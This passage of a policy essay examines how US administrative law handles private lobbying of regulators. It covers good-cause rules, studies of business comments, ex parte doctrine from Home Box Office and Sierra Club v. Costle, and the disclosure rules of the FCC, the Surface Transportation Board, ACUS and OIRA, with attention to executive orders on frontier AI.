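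Few agencies had tried the memorandum's theory by June 2026. Agencies had more often used good cause for other purposes, especially to postpone deadlines. In July 2025, for instance, EPA issued an interim final rule giving oil and gas companies more time to meet limits on methane and other pollutants. EPA said prior comment was unnecessary because the changes were small. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the effects on public health were not small. In December, EPA issued a final version that responded to comments, and the court dismissed the challenge to the interim rule as moot. No court decided whether EPA had good cause to give the companies four months of delay without prior comment.

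Another court could still rule on good cause in a parallel case about iron and steel plants, because it combined the challenges to the interim and final rules. It heard argument in May 2026.

Some agencies have cited the president's instructions as their reason for skipping comment. In April 2025 the Energy Department repealed a regulation on showerheads about a week after Trump ordered it to, with no comment period before or after and no explanation beyond the order. Little was at stake, since nearly all showerheads already met the standard, and Hart-Curran and Kranz found no legal challenge. But if courts accepted this approach, a company that won over the president in private could get a binding rule changed without the public seeing a proposal. Courts have not been receptive so far. In December 2025 a federal court in Massachusetts held that a presidential directive did not sufficiently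 explain agencies' decision to pause approvals of wind energy projects.

It is less clear whether agencies are skipping comment more often overall. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), an advocacy group, found that the administration did not use notice and comment for about 31% of the final rules it issued from January 20 to July 31, 2025. GAO had earlier found higher rates for 2003 to 2010, at 35% for major rules and 44% for other rules. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of rules, so the comparison is rough. The argument for skipping comment since 2025 is more unusual. EPA used the ground that comment was "unnecessary" for the methane deadlines, and Trump recommended it for repeals, but only 13 of the 82 good-cause rules in GAO's later study relied on it. None of this proves that companies privately asked for the changes, though some plainly benefited.

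### Do business comments change rules?

When agencies do take comments, businesses write a large share of them. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Companies and trade groups filed 57% of the comments, and public interest groups filed 6%. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the content of final rules, that other commenters did not, and that business influence grew as the business share of the comments rose. Most of these rules had attracted little public attention, so the result may not hold for a highly publicized rule.

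Other researchers have reached different conclusions. In 1998 Marissa Golden studied eight rules and found that agencies generally resisted major changes. When they did make changes, they tended to side with commenters who supported the proposal over those who criticised it. Eight rules is a small sample, but the finding is a reason not to assume that the most vocal critics prevail. Yackee's *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006) used 40 rules and 1,444 comments to show that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention. Attention from the president made no such difference. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar, interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies do change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organisations.

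Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied 90 EPA rules limiting toxic air pollution, issued between 1994 and 2009, each for a different type of industrial plant. Law students went through the index of each docket and recorded every contact with an outside group, including the letters, meetings and calls that EPA had logged before it published a proposal and invited comments. They also read EPA's explanation of each final rule and noted whether the agency had agreed to weaken or strengthen its proposal.

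| Stage | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Before the proposal: informal contacts per rule | 84 | 0.7 |
| Comment period: comments per rule | 35 | 2.4 |
| After the final rule: rules each side challenged alone | 9 | 4 |

Industry and public interest groups both challenged another seven rules after they were final. The imbalance was therefore greatest before the proposal, when the public had no draft to read. Officials had invited much of this contact. In addition to the 84 informal contacts, the dockets recorded an average of 86 written exchanges per rule that arose from EPA's formal requests for information. EPA needed to learn from factory owners how their factories worked and what the best pollution controls could achieve.

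Industry commented on all of the rules, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half. On average, EPA made 13 significant changes to a proposal in response to comments, and 83% of the changes weakened it. EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

Public interest groups appear to have been active in court. EPA issued 73% of the rules under court orders enforcing deadlines set by Congress, and Wagner and colleagues believe that environmental groups brought most or all of the lawsuits that led to those orders. The groups may have judged that getting any limit mattered more than arguing over its details. The strategy could have backfired, because an agency rushing to meet a deadline depends even more on the companies that already have the data.

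These figures have several weaknesses. EPA did not have to log contacts before the proposal, so its records are incomplete, although former employees thought the agency had not favoured one side in what it recorded. The researchers assumed that requests to weaken a rule came from industry. They could not reliably separate large changes from small ones, and the students sometimes disagreed widely about how to classify a change, especially when public interest groups had asked for it. These problems are unlikely to account for the gap in contacts, which is very wide, but the figures on who won are less reliable.

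Counting comments by type of organisation can also understate business participation. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched grants from companies' charitable foundations with comments on federal rules. Shortly after receiving a grant from a company, a nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments were more similar to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. When a company's recent grantees had also commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was more similar to the company's comment.

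When a company and a charity it funds submit comments that agree, an official may reasonably take this as independent confirmation, because the docket shows both comments but not the grant. Notice and comment can therefore leave part of an attempt at influence undisclosed even when every comment is public. Such agreement doesn't prove that the company bought the charity's opinion. Companies may give money to organisations that already agree with them, and a grant may only pay for the staff time needed to write a comment the organisation already wanted to write.

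### Did the comments cause the changes?

Business comments may do less to weaken rules than these studies suggest. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, the more comments industry filed on a rule, the more often EPA weakened it, with a correlation of 0.56 (where 1 would be a perfect match). But the number of changes in industry's favour also rose with the number of comments from public interest groups, who were presumably not asking for weaker rules. The researchers attribute this to the two sides' comments rising together. A complicated or contentious rule probably attracts more comments from everybody and undergoes more changes whoever comments, which may explain some of the correlation with industry comments.

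Businesses may also win changes to rules because their objections are right. If a manufacturer shows that a required filter will not fit its furnaces, deleting the requirement may be the correct decision, even though it counts as weakening the rule in this kind of study. One EPA official said that if the agency worked alone from textbooks, it would end up "writing rules that are ridiculous". Lawyers who represent industry also say that EPA listens most to comments on technical problems. If business comments contain better information, an agency that follows them is serving the APA's purpose.

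This explanation is plausible, but the findings above can't confirm it because none compares business comments with equally well-informed comments from others. Tran and colleagues' citation counts suggest that business comments on AI rules aren't better researched than others, but the counts don't capture information that only a company has about its own product. Rivals and critics can challenge the company's account during the comment period if they have the expertise and money to take part.

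The law may favor business. Under the logical-outgrowth doctrine, deleting a proposed requirement is safer than adding a new one because it is less likely to surprise anyone. An agency may have to start again with a new proposal to adopt the substantially stricter rule a public interest group wants, but it can usually grant a company's request for an exemption without doing so. An agency with no sympathy for industry could therefore accept more of industry's requests. Wagner and colleagues also raise the possibility that EPA deliberately proposed stricter rules than it wanted, expecting to make concessions.

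There is good evidence that businesses take part far more than public interest groups do, and fairly good evidence that rules tend to move toward what businesses want after the comment period. It is uncertain how much of that shift the comments caused and whether it made the rules worse. Most of the data come from the 1990s and 2000s, and the most detailed study covers a single agency and a single kind of pollution. AI companies disagree with one another more openly than, for example, coke oven owners do, which might make their comments a better check on each other.

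### Why the drafting stage escapes

The doctrines that block late bargains give everyone a reason to bargain early. An agency that makes a big change after the comment period may have to start again, so it tries to publish a proposal that is nearly finished. A senior agency attorney said the aim was to "get it right the first time". Companies understand this, and one corporate official recalled spending about nine months writing a 300-page draft regulation, with technical data, and giving it to EPA before the agency had really begun work. "It had a tremendous impact," the official said. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of EPA, compared notice and comment to Kabuki theatre, a stylised display of something that really happens elsewhere.

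The comparison to Kabuki theater is a little unfair, since EPA made an average of 13 changes per rule after reading comments. But section 553 only lets the public compare a proposal with the final rule. The public can see who filed comments, what the commenters argued, what the agency changed and how it justified the change. That comparison doesn't show options that officials dropped before the proposal, or rules they decided not to propose. Outsiders may not know that drafting has begun, but the companies often do, because the agency has written to them for information.

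Some rules also change during OIRA's review, outside the comment process. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied more than 1,500 reviewed rules and found that lobbying was associated with changes during review. Changes were more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. As with comments, the lobbying may not have caused the changes, because businesses may lobby hardest when they already expect to succeed.

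The 90-day review window in the May draft of the 2026 order shows what notice and comment might have added. Suppose Congress had authorized an agency to make frontier model review a legislative rule, and the agency had proposed a window of up to 90 days. The public would have seen an official text, and security researchers could have explained why they needed the time. To cut the window to 30 days, the agency would have had to answer them in writing and give reasons that could survive in court. It might well have succeeded, since 30 days is a fairly natural outgrowth of "up to 90". But if David Sacks or a company had persuaded officials to shorten the window before the proposal came out, the public would have seen only the 30-day figure, and section 553 would not have required anyone to disclose that it had once been 90.

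## When must a private conversation with a regulator be disclosed?

Section 553 does not address private conversations, so a company may meet the officials writing an ordinary rule without anyone having to tell the public. Any duty to disclose has to come from another statute, from the agency's own regulations, or from judges who think they cannot review a rule fairly without knowing what people told the agency. Judges tried to create a general duty in 1977 but had largely given it up by 1981. Disclosure now depends mostly on which agency holds the meeting.

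### The ban in trial-like proceedings

The APA bans private contacts in formal proceedings, which resemble trials. An agency must hold a formal proceeding when a statute requires it to decide on the record after a hearing. Under section 557(d), which the National Archives reproduces, neither an interested outsider nor an official likely to take part in the decision may communicate privately with the other about the merits. The ban begins no later than when the agency announces the hearing, and earlier for anyone who knows an announcement is coming.

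An official who receives a forbidden message must put it and any reply on the public record. If the message was oral, the official must write a memorandum of its substance for the record. The agency can also make a party that knowingly broke the ban explain why it should not lose its case as a result. This is a strong deterrent because the party risks losing the decision it was lobbying for.

In a trial-like case, a few named parties compete, and each has a right to answer the evidence against it. A general rule may affect thousands of people, and officials may need to talk to many of them to write it well. Most agency rulemaking is informal, as the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroads, noted in the Federal Register (2018). Section 557(d) therefore does not cover most rulemaking.

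### An attempt to extend the ban

Some informal rulemakings resemble contests between companies. In 1959 the D.C. Circuit overturned a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decision about where to assign a television channel because a company had lobbied commissioners in private. The FCC had used informal rulemaking, but the judges held that it was resolving "conflicting private claims to a valuable privilege" and that basic fairness required it to do so in the open.

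The same court went much further in *Home Box Office Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). The FCC had restricted the films and sports that cable companies could show for a separate fee, to keep popular programmes on free broadcast television. Henry Geller, who had taken part in the proceeding, complained about private lobbying, and the judges ordered the FCC to list every private presentation. The FCC's response ran to more than 60 pages and described contacts with almost every party, including Geller. The FCC had invited such contacts in its notices.

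The list gave the judges a rough log of meetings in the five months between the final oral argument in October 1974 and the adoption of the rules in March 1975. Broadcasters met FCC personnel about 18 times, cable companies nine times, and film and sports interests five times each. The public interest groups in the case had no meetings. According to Geller, the FCC's tentative decisions leaked after each closed meeting, and lobbyists for both broadcasters and cable companies rushed to object. They were in effect commenting on drafts that the public had not seen.

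These counts measure access, and the judges acknowledged that they could not draw firm conclusions about its effect on the rules. They were more troubled by an FCC statement that broadcasters had privately described the kind of regulation they "could live with". If the broadcasters' real positions differed from their public comments, and the FCC relied on what they said in private, the public debate had been a sham.

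Besides finding secrecy unfair, the judges had two main objections to it. First, a court has to test a rule against the information the agency had, and if some of that information is secret, the agency's explanation may be fictional. Second, a company's private claims may be biased, inaccurate or incomplete. Showing them only to the judges would not have been enough, because the people best able to expose the faults are usually the company's opponents, and they can't do so without knowing what it claimed.

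The court therefore told officials to refuse to discuss a rule with interested private parties once the agency had published its proposal. If a contact happened anyway, they had to put the document or a summary of the conversation in the public file immediately. Officials generally did not have to file earlier contacts, but an agency that based its rule on information from one had to disclose that information. The judges set aside the cable rules, partly on free speech grounds, and ordered the FCC to hold a hearing into who had lobbied it and how.

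Judge George MacKinnon agreed with this result but thought the new duty was far too broad. He would have limited it to rules that settle competing private claims or treat competing businesses selectively when a lot of money is at stake. As FCC Commissioner Quello pointed out, the D.C. Circuit soon adopted MacKinnon's position in another case, *Action for Children's Television v. FCC*, and called the *Home Box Office* opinion "a clear departure from established law".

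MacKinnon's distinction would be hard to apply to frontier AI. A capability threshold is written as a general rule, but if only half a dozen companies have models near it, moving it slightly could burden one of them and spare its closest rival.

### The Supreme Court limits what judges can add

The Supreme Court undermined *Home Box Office* in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1978), a case that did not concern private contacts. The D.C. Circuit had overturned an Atomic Energy Commission rule on the environmental effects of nuclear fuel because it thought the agency's procedures were inadequate, although the agency had done more than section 553 required. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that section 553 generally sets the maximum procedure that courts may impose on an agency making rules. Agencies can choose to do more, but courts can require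 more only in "extremely rare" circumstances, if ever.

The justices reasoned that the APA settled a long political fight over procedure, and that judges should not reopen it. They also thought that agencies know their industries better than courts do and can design procedures to suit them. On this view, Congress or the agency, not the courts, should decide whether to require a record of every meeting. A court can still overturn a rule that the agency's evidence doesn't support, but it can't easily overturn one just because officials talked to one side in private. The same reasoning could also be used against the judge-made duty to disclose the data behind a proposal.

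### The coal lobby and the undisclosed meeting with the president

The leading case on private contacts is now the D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981). In 1979 EPA limited sulphur dioxide from new coal-fired power stations to 1.2 pounds per million British thermal units. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) alleged that EPA had been moving toward a limit of 0.55 pounds until the coal industry launched an "ex parte blitz" after the comment period closed in January. EPA had circulated a draft with a stricter limit than the one it adopted. It received almost 300 written submissions after the comment period and put them all in the docket. EDF also objected to nine meetings. Two of them included the National Coal Association and Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, who represented the coal state of West Virginia.

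EPA said it kept the looser limit because a stricter one would discourage power companies from buying high-sulphur coal from the Midwest and the northern Appalachians. The coal association had supplied some of the figures at a meeting on April 5, but its data came within five percentage points of EPA's own analysis. So even with this much lobbying, it is hard to say whether pressure or evidence changed the officials' minds.

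The judges upheld the rule. They considered the timing, source, form and content of each late contact, and how far EPA had disclosed it, rather than labeling them all "ex parte". They observed that in 1976 Congress had tightened the ban on ex parte contacts in formal proceedings but had declined to extend it to section 553, despite testimony urging it to. They also defended lobbying in principle, reasoning that unelected officials owe part of their legitimacy to being open to the people they regulate, and that informal contacts can bring an agency information and support.

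EPA was working under the Clean Air Act, which has stricter record requirements than the APA. The Act requires EPA to docket documents "of central relevance" to a rule, and forbids it to base the rule on information or data that is not in the docket. Because a company could avoid these requirements by speaking instead of writing, the judges inferred that EPA must sometimes docket a summary of a conversation. But they left EPA to decide which conversations were important enough, and outsiders can hardly dispute that decision if they never hear of the conversation.

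EPA had left two of the nine meetings out of the docket. One was a briefing for Senate staff, which EPA said it had omitted by mistake. The other was an hour-long White House meeting on April 30, 1979, where EPA officials discussed the options with President Carter and senior staff. EDF found out about both only after the rule was final, when it obtained an EPA official's calendar under the Freedom of Information Act.

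The court held that EPA did not have to docket the meeting with the president. The judges reasoned that a president has to supervise the executive branch, and that EPA was not using any information or data from the meeting to justify its rule. They said disclosure might be necessary if such a conversation concerned a dispute between particular parties, or if a statute required the agency to docket the facts behind its rule and those facts came from the meeting. They also acknowledged that undisclosed "Presidential prodding" could lead the agency to a different rule than it would otherwise have chosen, and that no court could detect this if the record supported both rules. They accepted that risk because they did not think Congress wanted rulemaking to be free of politics.

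This means a company might influence an agency without leaving a trace in its docket, by persuading the White House, which then persuades the agency. On April 23, a week before the session with Carter, the president's assistant Stuart Eizenstat met in Byrd's office with EPA's head and coal association officials. EPA docketed a summary of that meeting, and the opinion contains no evidence that Eizenstat took the association's case to the president. The judges did not decide what EPA would have had to disclose if he had.

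Congressional pressure would have invalidated the rule only if it had pushed EPA to consider something the statute made irrelevant and had affected the decision. The court took this test from an earlier case in which a congressman had threatened to withhold money for Washington's subway unless the transport secretary approved a bridge. Byrd had argued about how the limit would affect coal reserves, which was relevant, and the judges found no sign that he had threatened anyone. *D.C. Circuit Upholds NSPS for Coal-Fired Plants* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1981) described the decision in its full headline as ratifying White House and congressional input into rulemaking.

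The docket was less useful to EDF than the court's count of seven recorded meetings suggests. EPA filed its summaries of four of the seven on May 30 or June 1, the court-ordered deadline for the rule, though one of those four meetings had taken place on March 14. The memorandum on the May 2 meeting with Byrd and the coal association was 49 words long, and the judges called it "not very informative". But three of the four meetings summarized in those last days were briefings for other government officials, and EDF did get a real chance to answer the industry's main evidence. EPA gave EDF advance notice of the April 5 meeting, where EDF questioned the coal association's figures, and EDF sent a detailed rebuttal two weeks later.

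The two D.C. Circuit decisions disagree mainly about the purpose of disclosure. The judges in *Home Box Office* wanted opponents to be able to answer a private argument, while those in *Sierra Club* mostly wanted enough on file for a court to check the agency's stated reasons. Late or thin summaries may still allow that check. The *Sierra Club* view has prevailed. According to the Surface Transportation Board's 2018 Federal Register notice, courts often cite the case to support the view that private contacts are generally permissible in informal rulemaking.

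### What ACUS advises at each stage

Since courts seldom require disclosure, agencies have had to write their own policies. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) first advised them on private contacts in 1977, in response to *Home Box Office*, and revised its advice in Recommendation 2014-4. ACUS opposes a general ban on these contacts and recommends that agencies treat them differently depending on the stage of the rulemaking.

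| Stage | ACUS's advice to agencies |
|---|---|
| Before the proposal | Do not restrict contacts. Agencies may disclose them later, in the proposal or in the docket |
| After the proposal | Disclose who took part, when and where, and summarise what they said. Docket all written submissions. If there are too many requests for meetings, consider a public one |
| After comments close | Decide whether to allow contacts at all. Disclose significant new information before relying on it, and consider reopening comments. If many people ask for meetings, consider a period for replies |

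The advice to leave early contacts unrestricted follows a 1995 instruction in which President Clinton told agencies to drop rules that limited communication before a proposal. He exempted rules that only required agencies to disclose a meeting's time, place, purpose and participants. An agency could therefore publish a log of these details for its early meetings without going against Clinton or ACUS. The log would show the public that drafting had begun and who was taking part, but not what they wanted.

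ACUS lets an agency ask the outside party to write the summary of a meeting, but holds the agency responsible for making sure the summary is adequate. It also suggests that agencies may need stricter policies for rules that settle competing claims to a valuable privilege, which preserves a version of MacKinnon's distinction.

The recommendation does not cover discussions within an agency or several indirect ways of reaching one. It leaves out White House review, including meetings at OIRA, and conversations between agencies. It also sets aside the special problems of contacts with members of Congress and with state and foreign governments. An agency could have followed the recommendation fully and still kept Carter's session with EPA out of the docket. The recommendation also excludes guidance documents, even when an agency voluntarily takes public comments on them.

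### How the FCC's disclosure rule works

The FCC, whose conduct led to *Home Box Office*, now has one of the more detailed disclosure systems. The FCC's *When are Ex Parte Presentations Allowed?* describes three classes of proceedings. In "exempt" proceedings, people may lobby freely without filing anything. In "restricted" ones, private contacts are generally forbidden. In "permit-but-disclose" proceedings, private contacts are allowed but must be disclosed. This last class includes most informal rulemakings once the FCC has released a proposal, but not rulemakings to allot a broadcast channel, the kind of contest that caused the trouble in 1959. Under the eCFR's *Restricted proceedings*, any proceeding that the FCC has not listed as exempt or permit-but-disclose is restricted.

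The main rule, 47 CFR 1.1206 (eCFR, *Permit-but-disclose proceedings*), requires the person who lobbied to file a notice, normally within two business days. The notice must list everyone who took part in the meeting and summarise all the data and arguments presented. A list of topics is not enough, and a description of one or two sentences generally isn't either. A lobbyist who repeats points from an earlier filing may cite the page or paragraph instead of summarising them again.

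Suppose the FCC has proposed a limit on radio interference from a new satellite service. On a Tuesday, two engineers and a lawyer from a satellite company tell a commissioner's adviser that the limit is twice as strict as it needs to be, and show slides of their test results. The company must file its notice by the end of Thursday. The notice must name the people at the meeting, state the company's objection and reasons, and summarise the results. A notice that said only that "the parties discussed the proposed interference limit" would break the rule. The company must also file the slides, because the FCC treats anything shown to staff as a written presentation. A rival that reads the notice on Friday can submit its own test results or ask for a meeting.

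The company's disclosure may leave out what the adviser said. The disclosure duty applies to presentations made to FCC decision-makers, and the rule does not expressly require the company to report their replies. If the adviser mentioned that two commissioners would accept a looser limit, the company would have valuable information that its rivals lacked.

The deadlines tighten as a decision approaches. The FCC prohibits most contacts about agenda items in the week before each of its monthly public meetings. Anyone who makes a presentation under an exception must file the notice the same day, and opponents have until the end of the next business day to reply. These rules address the risk that a company will get the last word in private, although one business day is not long to rebut a technical study.

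The rule also lets a company ask the FCC to withhold confidential material, but the company must then file a public copy with those parts blacked out. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could tell the public that it considered a security test dangerous to run, and share the details of the flaw that made it dangerous only with officials.

The FCC's rules are less strict for members of Congress and other federal bodies. Their presentations must be disclosed only if they are of substantial significance and clearly intended to affect the final decision, and FCC staff write the summary. This still goes beyond what the court required of EPA in *Sierra Club*. If a member of Congress telephones the FCC's chair to support a proposed rule, staff will put a memorandum of the call in the record.

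If a notice is incomplete or inaccurate, staff may ask the company to correct it. Staff should tell the FCC's general counsel if the company fails to correct it on time, or if violations are substantial or repeated. Section 1.1206 does not itself set a fine or cancel a decision that followed an undisclosed meeting, so enforcement depends largely on how willing officials are to pursue people they meet regularly.

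Some of the present requirements date from 2011, when the FCC closed a large loophole. Until then, people had to file a notice only if they presented information or arguments not already in the record, so a company could decide for itself that it had said nothing new and file nothing. The FCC also required more descriptive summaries, and it intended the changes to improve its oversight and enforcement.

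### From a ban to disclosure at the railroad regulator

The Surface Transportation Board and its predecessor, the Interstate Commerce Commission, banned private communication during rulemakings for four decades. The Commission decided in 1977 that such communication was "just as improper as it is during any other proceeding", and the Board kept the ban long after *Sierra Club* had made it legally unnecessary. In 2015 and 2016 the Board waived the ban for two rulemakings. This let its members and staff ask companies directly whether parts of a proposal would work, and many of the companies said they valued the meetings.

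In 2018 the Board replaced the ban with a disclosure rule. Contacts that take place before the Board proposes a rule are unrestricted and need not be disclosed. Railroads and their customers often oppose each other before the Board, but an association of small railroads and a coalition of rail customers both supported this part of the change. The railroad association argued that early contacts would bring the Board useful information without raising due process problems.

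After the Surface Transportation Board proposes a rule, outsiders may meet Board members until 20 days before the deadline for reply comments, and must promptly file a written summary of what was discussed. The Board's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2026) describes these arrangements and a dispute about them. The cutoff should give people who were not at a meeting time to read the summary and answer it in their replies. But it leaves companies only a short period to discuss other people's opening comments with the Board, and no time to discuss the replies.

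In 2025 the Association of American Railroads, which represents the large railroads, asked the Board to allow meetings after the replies come in, and to let outsiders meet staff without first going through a Board member. It offered its opponents a "modest opportunity" to comment in writing on the meeting summaries. The Freight Rail Customer Alliance objected that companies with the most resources would save their strongest arguments for private meetings rather than put them in comments everyone could answer. This resembles the worry in *Home Box Office*, except that under a disclosure rule opponents would eventually see the argument in a summary. Their difficulty would be getting enough time to reply and relying on the other side's account of what it had said.

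The Board decided in April 2026 to seek comments on several changes. It considered the disclosure process a success in rulemakings, but refused to allow private contacts in general in mergers between major railroads. These mergers have strict timetables and attract much public interest, and the Board thought picking which parties to meet could make access look unequal.

| Type of proceeding | Private contacts after the proposal or notice of hearing | Who records them |
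|---|---|---|
| Formal proceeding under section 557(d) | Banned | The official involved, if one happens |
| Ordinary rule under the APA alone | Allowed, with no general duty to disclose | Nobody, unless the agency has its own policy |
| Clean Air Act rule | Allowed, but EPA must docket whatever is centrally relevant | EPA |
| FCC rulemaking | Allowed until shortly before the decision, with notice normally due in two business days | The person who lobbied |
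| Surface Transportation Board rulemaking | Allowed until 20 days before replies are due, with prompt disclosure | The outside participants |

### Candour, thin summaries and early contacts

The argument against disclosure is that people will tell officials less if their competitors can read about it two days later. ACUS accepts this argument for sensitive fields, citing tax returns, which officials can face severe penalties for revealing. When the information is really sensitive, a public summary without the sensitive details seems better than no record, though it won't satisfy a company that wants to hide its position as well as its data.

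The evidence on how much disclosure reduces candour is indirect. The large railroads had been subject to the Board's rule for seven years when they asked for more meetings, and they accepted that the same disclosure requirements would apply. They probably would not have asked if disclosure had made the meetings worthless. But they may value meetings mainly as a chance to persuade, in which case their request is weak evidence that they still share awkward facts.

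Thin summaries are probably the more serious weakness. A company that writes its own notice has a reason to describe its best argument vaguely, since a clear description helps its rivals answer it. The FCC requires the company to send a copy to the officials who attended so they can spot omissions, but they may be too busy to check or may not mind what was left out. Having officials write the notice would avoid the company's incentive to be vague, but it would take more staff time and would not guarantee a better summary, as EPA's 49-word memorandum shows. A recording would be accurate, and the FCC accepts one for large meetings where a memorandum would be cumbersome, but people are likely to be most guarded when recorded.

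Better summaries would not help with contacts before a proposal, because the FCC, the Board and ACUS all leave those contacts free of any duty to disclose. In the EPA dockets that Wagner and colleagues studied, industry had its greatest advantage during this period. The gap is wider if an agency never publishes a proposal. When the FCC changes a rule without one, its permit-but-disclose requirements begin only when it releases the order making the change. An agency that copied the FCC's system exactly could set a threshold for frontier AI models this way and never have to disclose the conversations that shaped it.

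## What must the White House disclose when a president writes an order?

No general law requires a president to publish a draft executive order, take comments on it or disclose who asked for changes. A 1993 order by President Clinton requires OIRA, a White House office, to log its meetings with companies about agency rules, but this requirement doesn't cover executive orders. A company can therefore object to a draft executive order on AI without leaving the public record it would leave if it objected to an agency's AI rule at the White House.

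### How an order is drafted

The formal procedure dates from President Kennedy's *Executive Order 11030* (1962), available from the National Archives. The agency proposing an order sends a draft to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, with a letter explaining its purpose and effect. If OMB's director approves, the draft goes to the attorney general, who considers its form and legality, and then to the Office of the Federal Register, which checks it for typing errors and passes it to the president. In urgent cases the attorney general can send it straight to the president. If OMB's director or the attorney general disapproves, the draft can go to the president only with their reasons attached. Kennedy's order doesn't require anyone to record conversations with outsiders.

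Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, and Bale, in *A Norm Restored?*, describe the usual drafting process. Bale used to work at OMB and interviewed former senior officials there. The idea for an order may come from a White House aide or an agency, and whoever writes the first draft "has the pen". OMB circulates the draft to the agencies it affects. Those agencies may object that they lack the money or legal power to carry out the order, or that it gives their work to a rival agency. Their lawyers sometimes argue heatedly over a single word. Many orders go through at least three drafts. OMB's lawyers run the process but usually let the drafter settle disagreements about policy. Presidents rarely intervene before the end.

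A company could see or change the text at any of these stages.

| Stage | Who has the text | How a company might get involved |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | A White House aide or agency official | It suggests the order or supplies wording |
| Circulation | OMB and several agencies | It persuades an agency to raise its objection |
| Legal review | The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | It argues that the president lacks the power to impose a requirement |
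| Final White House review | The staff secretary and senior advisers | An adviser describes the draft and passes on its reaction |
| Signature | The president | It calls the president |

Kennedy's order does not require anyone in the table to disclose the contact. Influence at the circulation stage would be especially hard to detect, because OMB would receive the company's argument as an agency's comment and might not know it came from the company.

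Presidents can also skip the procedure. Richards notes that Kennedy set no consequences for ignoring it, and that presidents have issued important orders without following it. Early in Trump's first term, according to Bale, the White House told OMB that some drafts were "close-hold" and did not consult other agencies on them. The 2017 order restricting travel from seven mostly Muslim countries apparently never reached OMB, though the Office of Legal Counsel cleared it. After that, OMB's career staff stopped receiving drafts and learned about new orders when everyone else did. The Biden White House restored the older practice.

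Private influence is more powerful when a draft order isn't circulated to other agencies. If a company tells an aide that a security test is unworkable, and no rival or critic can see the draft, an engineer at another agency may be the only person able to point out a mistake. The 2026 order did at least go through weeks of negotiation between departments.

The public's legal right to see an executive order's text begins after the president signs it. A statute requires publication of executive orders in the Federal Register, except those that lack general applicability and legal effect or that bind only federal agencies and their staff. The White House can't deliver an order for publication until the president has signed it, so publication comes at least a day later, according to the Federal Register. One scholar cited by Richards argues that a president could avoid the duty to publish by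 calling the document something other than an order or proclamation. The duty also doesn't cover everything officials later write to carry out an order, so the 2026 order could be public while the framework stayed private.

### Why the APA does not bind the president

In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that courts cannot review a president's decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Massachusetts had sued under the act after losing a seat in the House of Representatives because of how the Commerce Department counted federal employees overseas in the 1990 census. The APA governs each "agency" and neither expressly includes nor excludes the president. Given the president's unique constitutional position, the justices decided that Congress would have to state clearly that it wanted courts to review a president's decisions under the act. They also refused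 to review the commerce secretary's census report under the APA, because it had no direct legal effect until the president acted on it.

Two years later, *Dalton v. Specter* applied this to complaints about secrecy. Opponents of closing the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard alleged that the commission recommending the closure had held closed meetings with the Navy and had added information to the record only after its public hearings ended. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the commission had broken the law, because the commission had only made a recommendation. The president had made the final decision, and the APA did not apply to the president. The justices added that when a statute leaves a decision to the president's discretion, courts can't review how the president used that discretion. A private meeting that could endanger a rule issued by an agency may therefore be beyond challenge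 if the agency only advises and the president decides.

The APA applies again once an agency carries out an order. Richards explains that a court can set aside an agency's action if it conflicts with a statute, and that people can usually challenge an order's legality by suing the officials who enforce it. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), for example, the D.C. Circuit blocked President Clinton's ban on government contracts with companies that permanently replaced striking workers, finding that it conflicted with federal labour law.

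Courts decide these lawsuits on what an order does and rarely consider how the president came to write it. The Constitution's guarantee of due process might in theory require a hearing before some orders, but Richards reports that procedural challenges to executive orders have not succeeded. A company's rival could win by showing that an order exceeds the president's powers, but it would not normally be enough to show that the company had dictated a clause by phone.

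Suppose that after such a call, a president orders an agency to require tests of AI models but to exempt those sold only to businesses. If the agency does this through a legislative rule, it will normally have to go through notice and comment, and critics could attack the exemption even if they never learned about the call. If the president instead asks agencies to write a voluntary procedure, they may never make a binding decision that anyone can challenge.

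### What OIRA discloses about agency rules

The disclosure rules at OIRA grew out of complaints much like those about the 2026 order. In 1981 President Reagan began requiring agencies to send their major rules to OIRA for review, and critics soon objected that business groups were lobbying it off the record. OIRA promised in 1986 to keep a public record of who attended its meetings, according to the Center for Effective Government. Clinton's Executive Order 12866 made disclosure a requirement of the review system.

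Clinton's order allows only OIRA's administrator or a chosen deputy to hear outsiders' views, in person or by telephone, on the substance of a rule under review. OIRA must invite the agency that wrote the rule to any meeting. In *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, Clark (2025), then OIRA's acting administrator, explained how the office applies these provisions. OIRA posts the subject, date and participants of each meeting online, along with any documents the visitors hand over. It forwards written comments to the agency within 10 working days, and the agency puts them in the docket. Officials at the meetings may ask questions but don't reveal what is in the draft rule. In May 2026, by contrast, White House officials gave companies details of the draft order.

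Clinton also addressed disputes that reach the president. While the president considers a disagreement over a rule, presidential advisers must ask outsiders to put their views in writing and must forward those views for the public docket.

POGO's *OMB Violates President's Executive Order on Transparency in Rulemaking* quotes provisions that require the agency, after the rule is published, to identify the substantive changes it made after sending its draft to OIRA and, separately, those that OIRA suggested. OIRA must then release "all documents exchanged" with the agency during the review. Clark, however, treated most of these documents as confidential and offered only the agency's original draft, on request, and written correspondence between senior officials.

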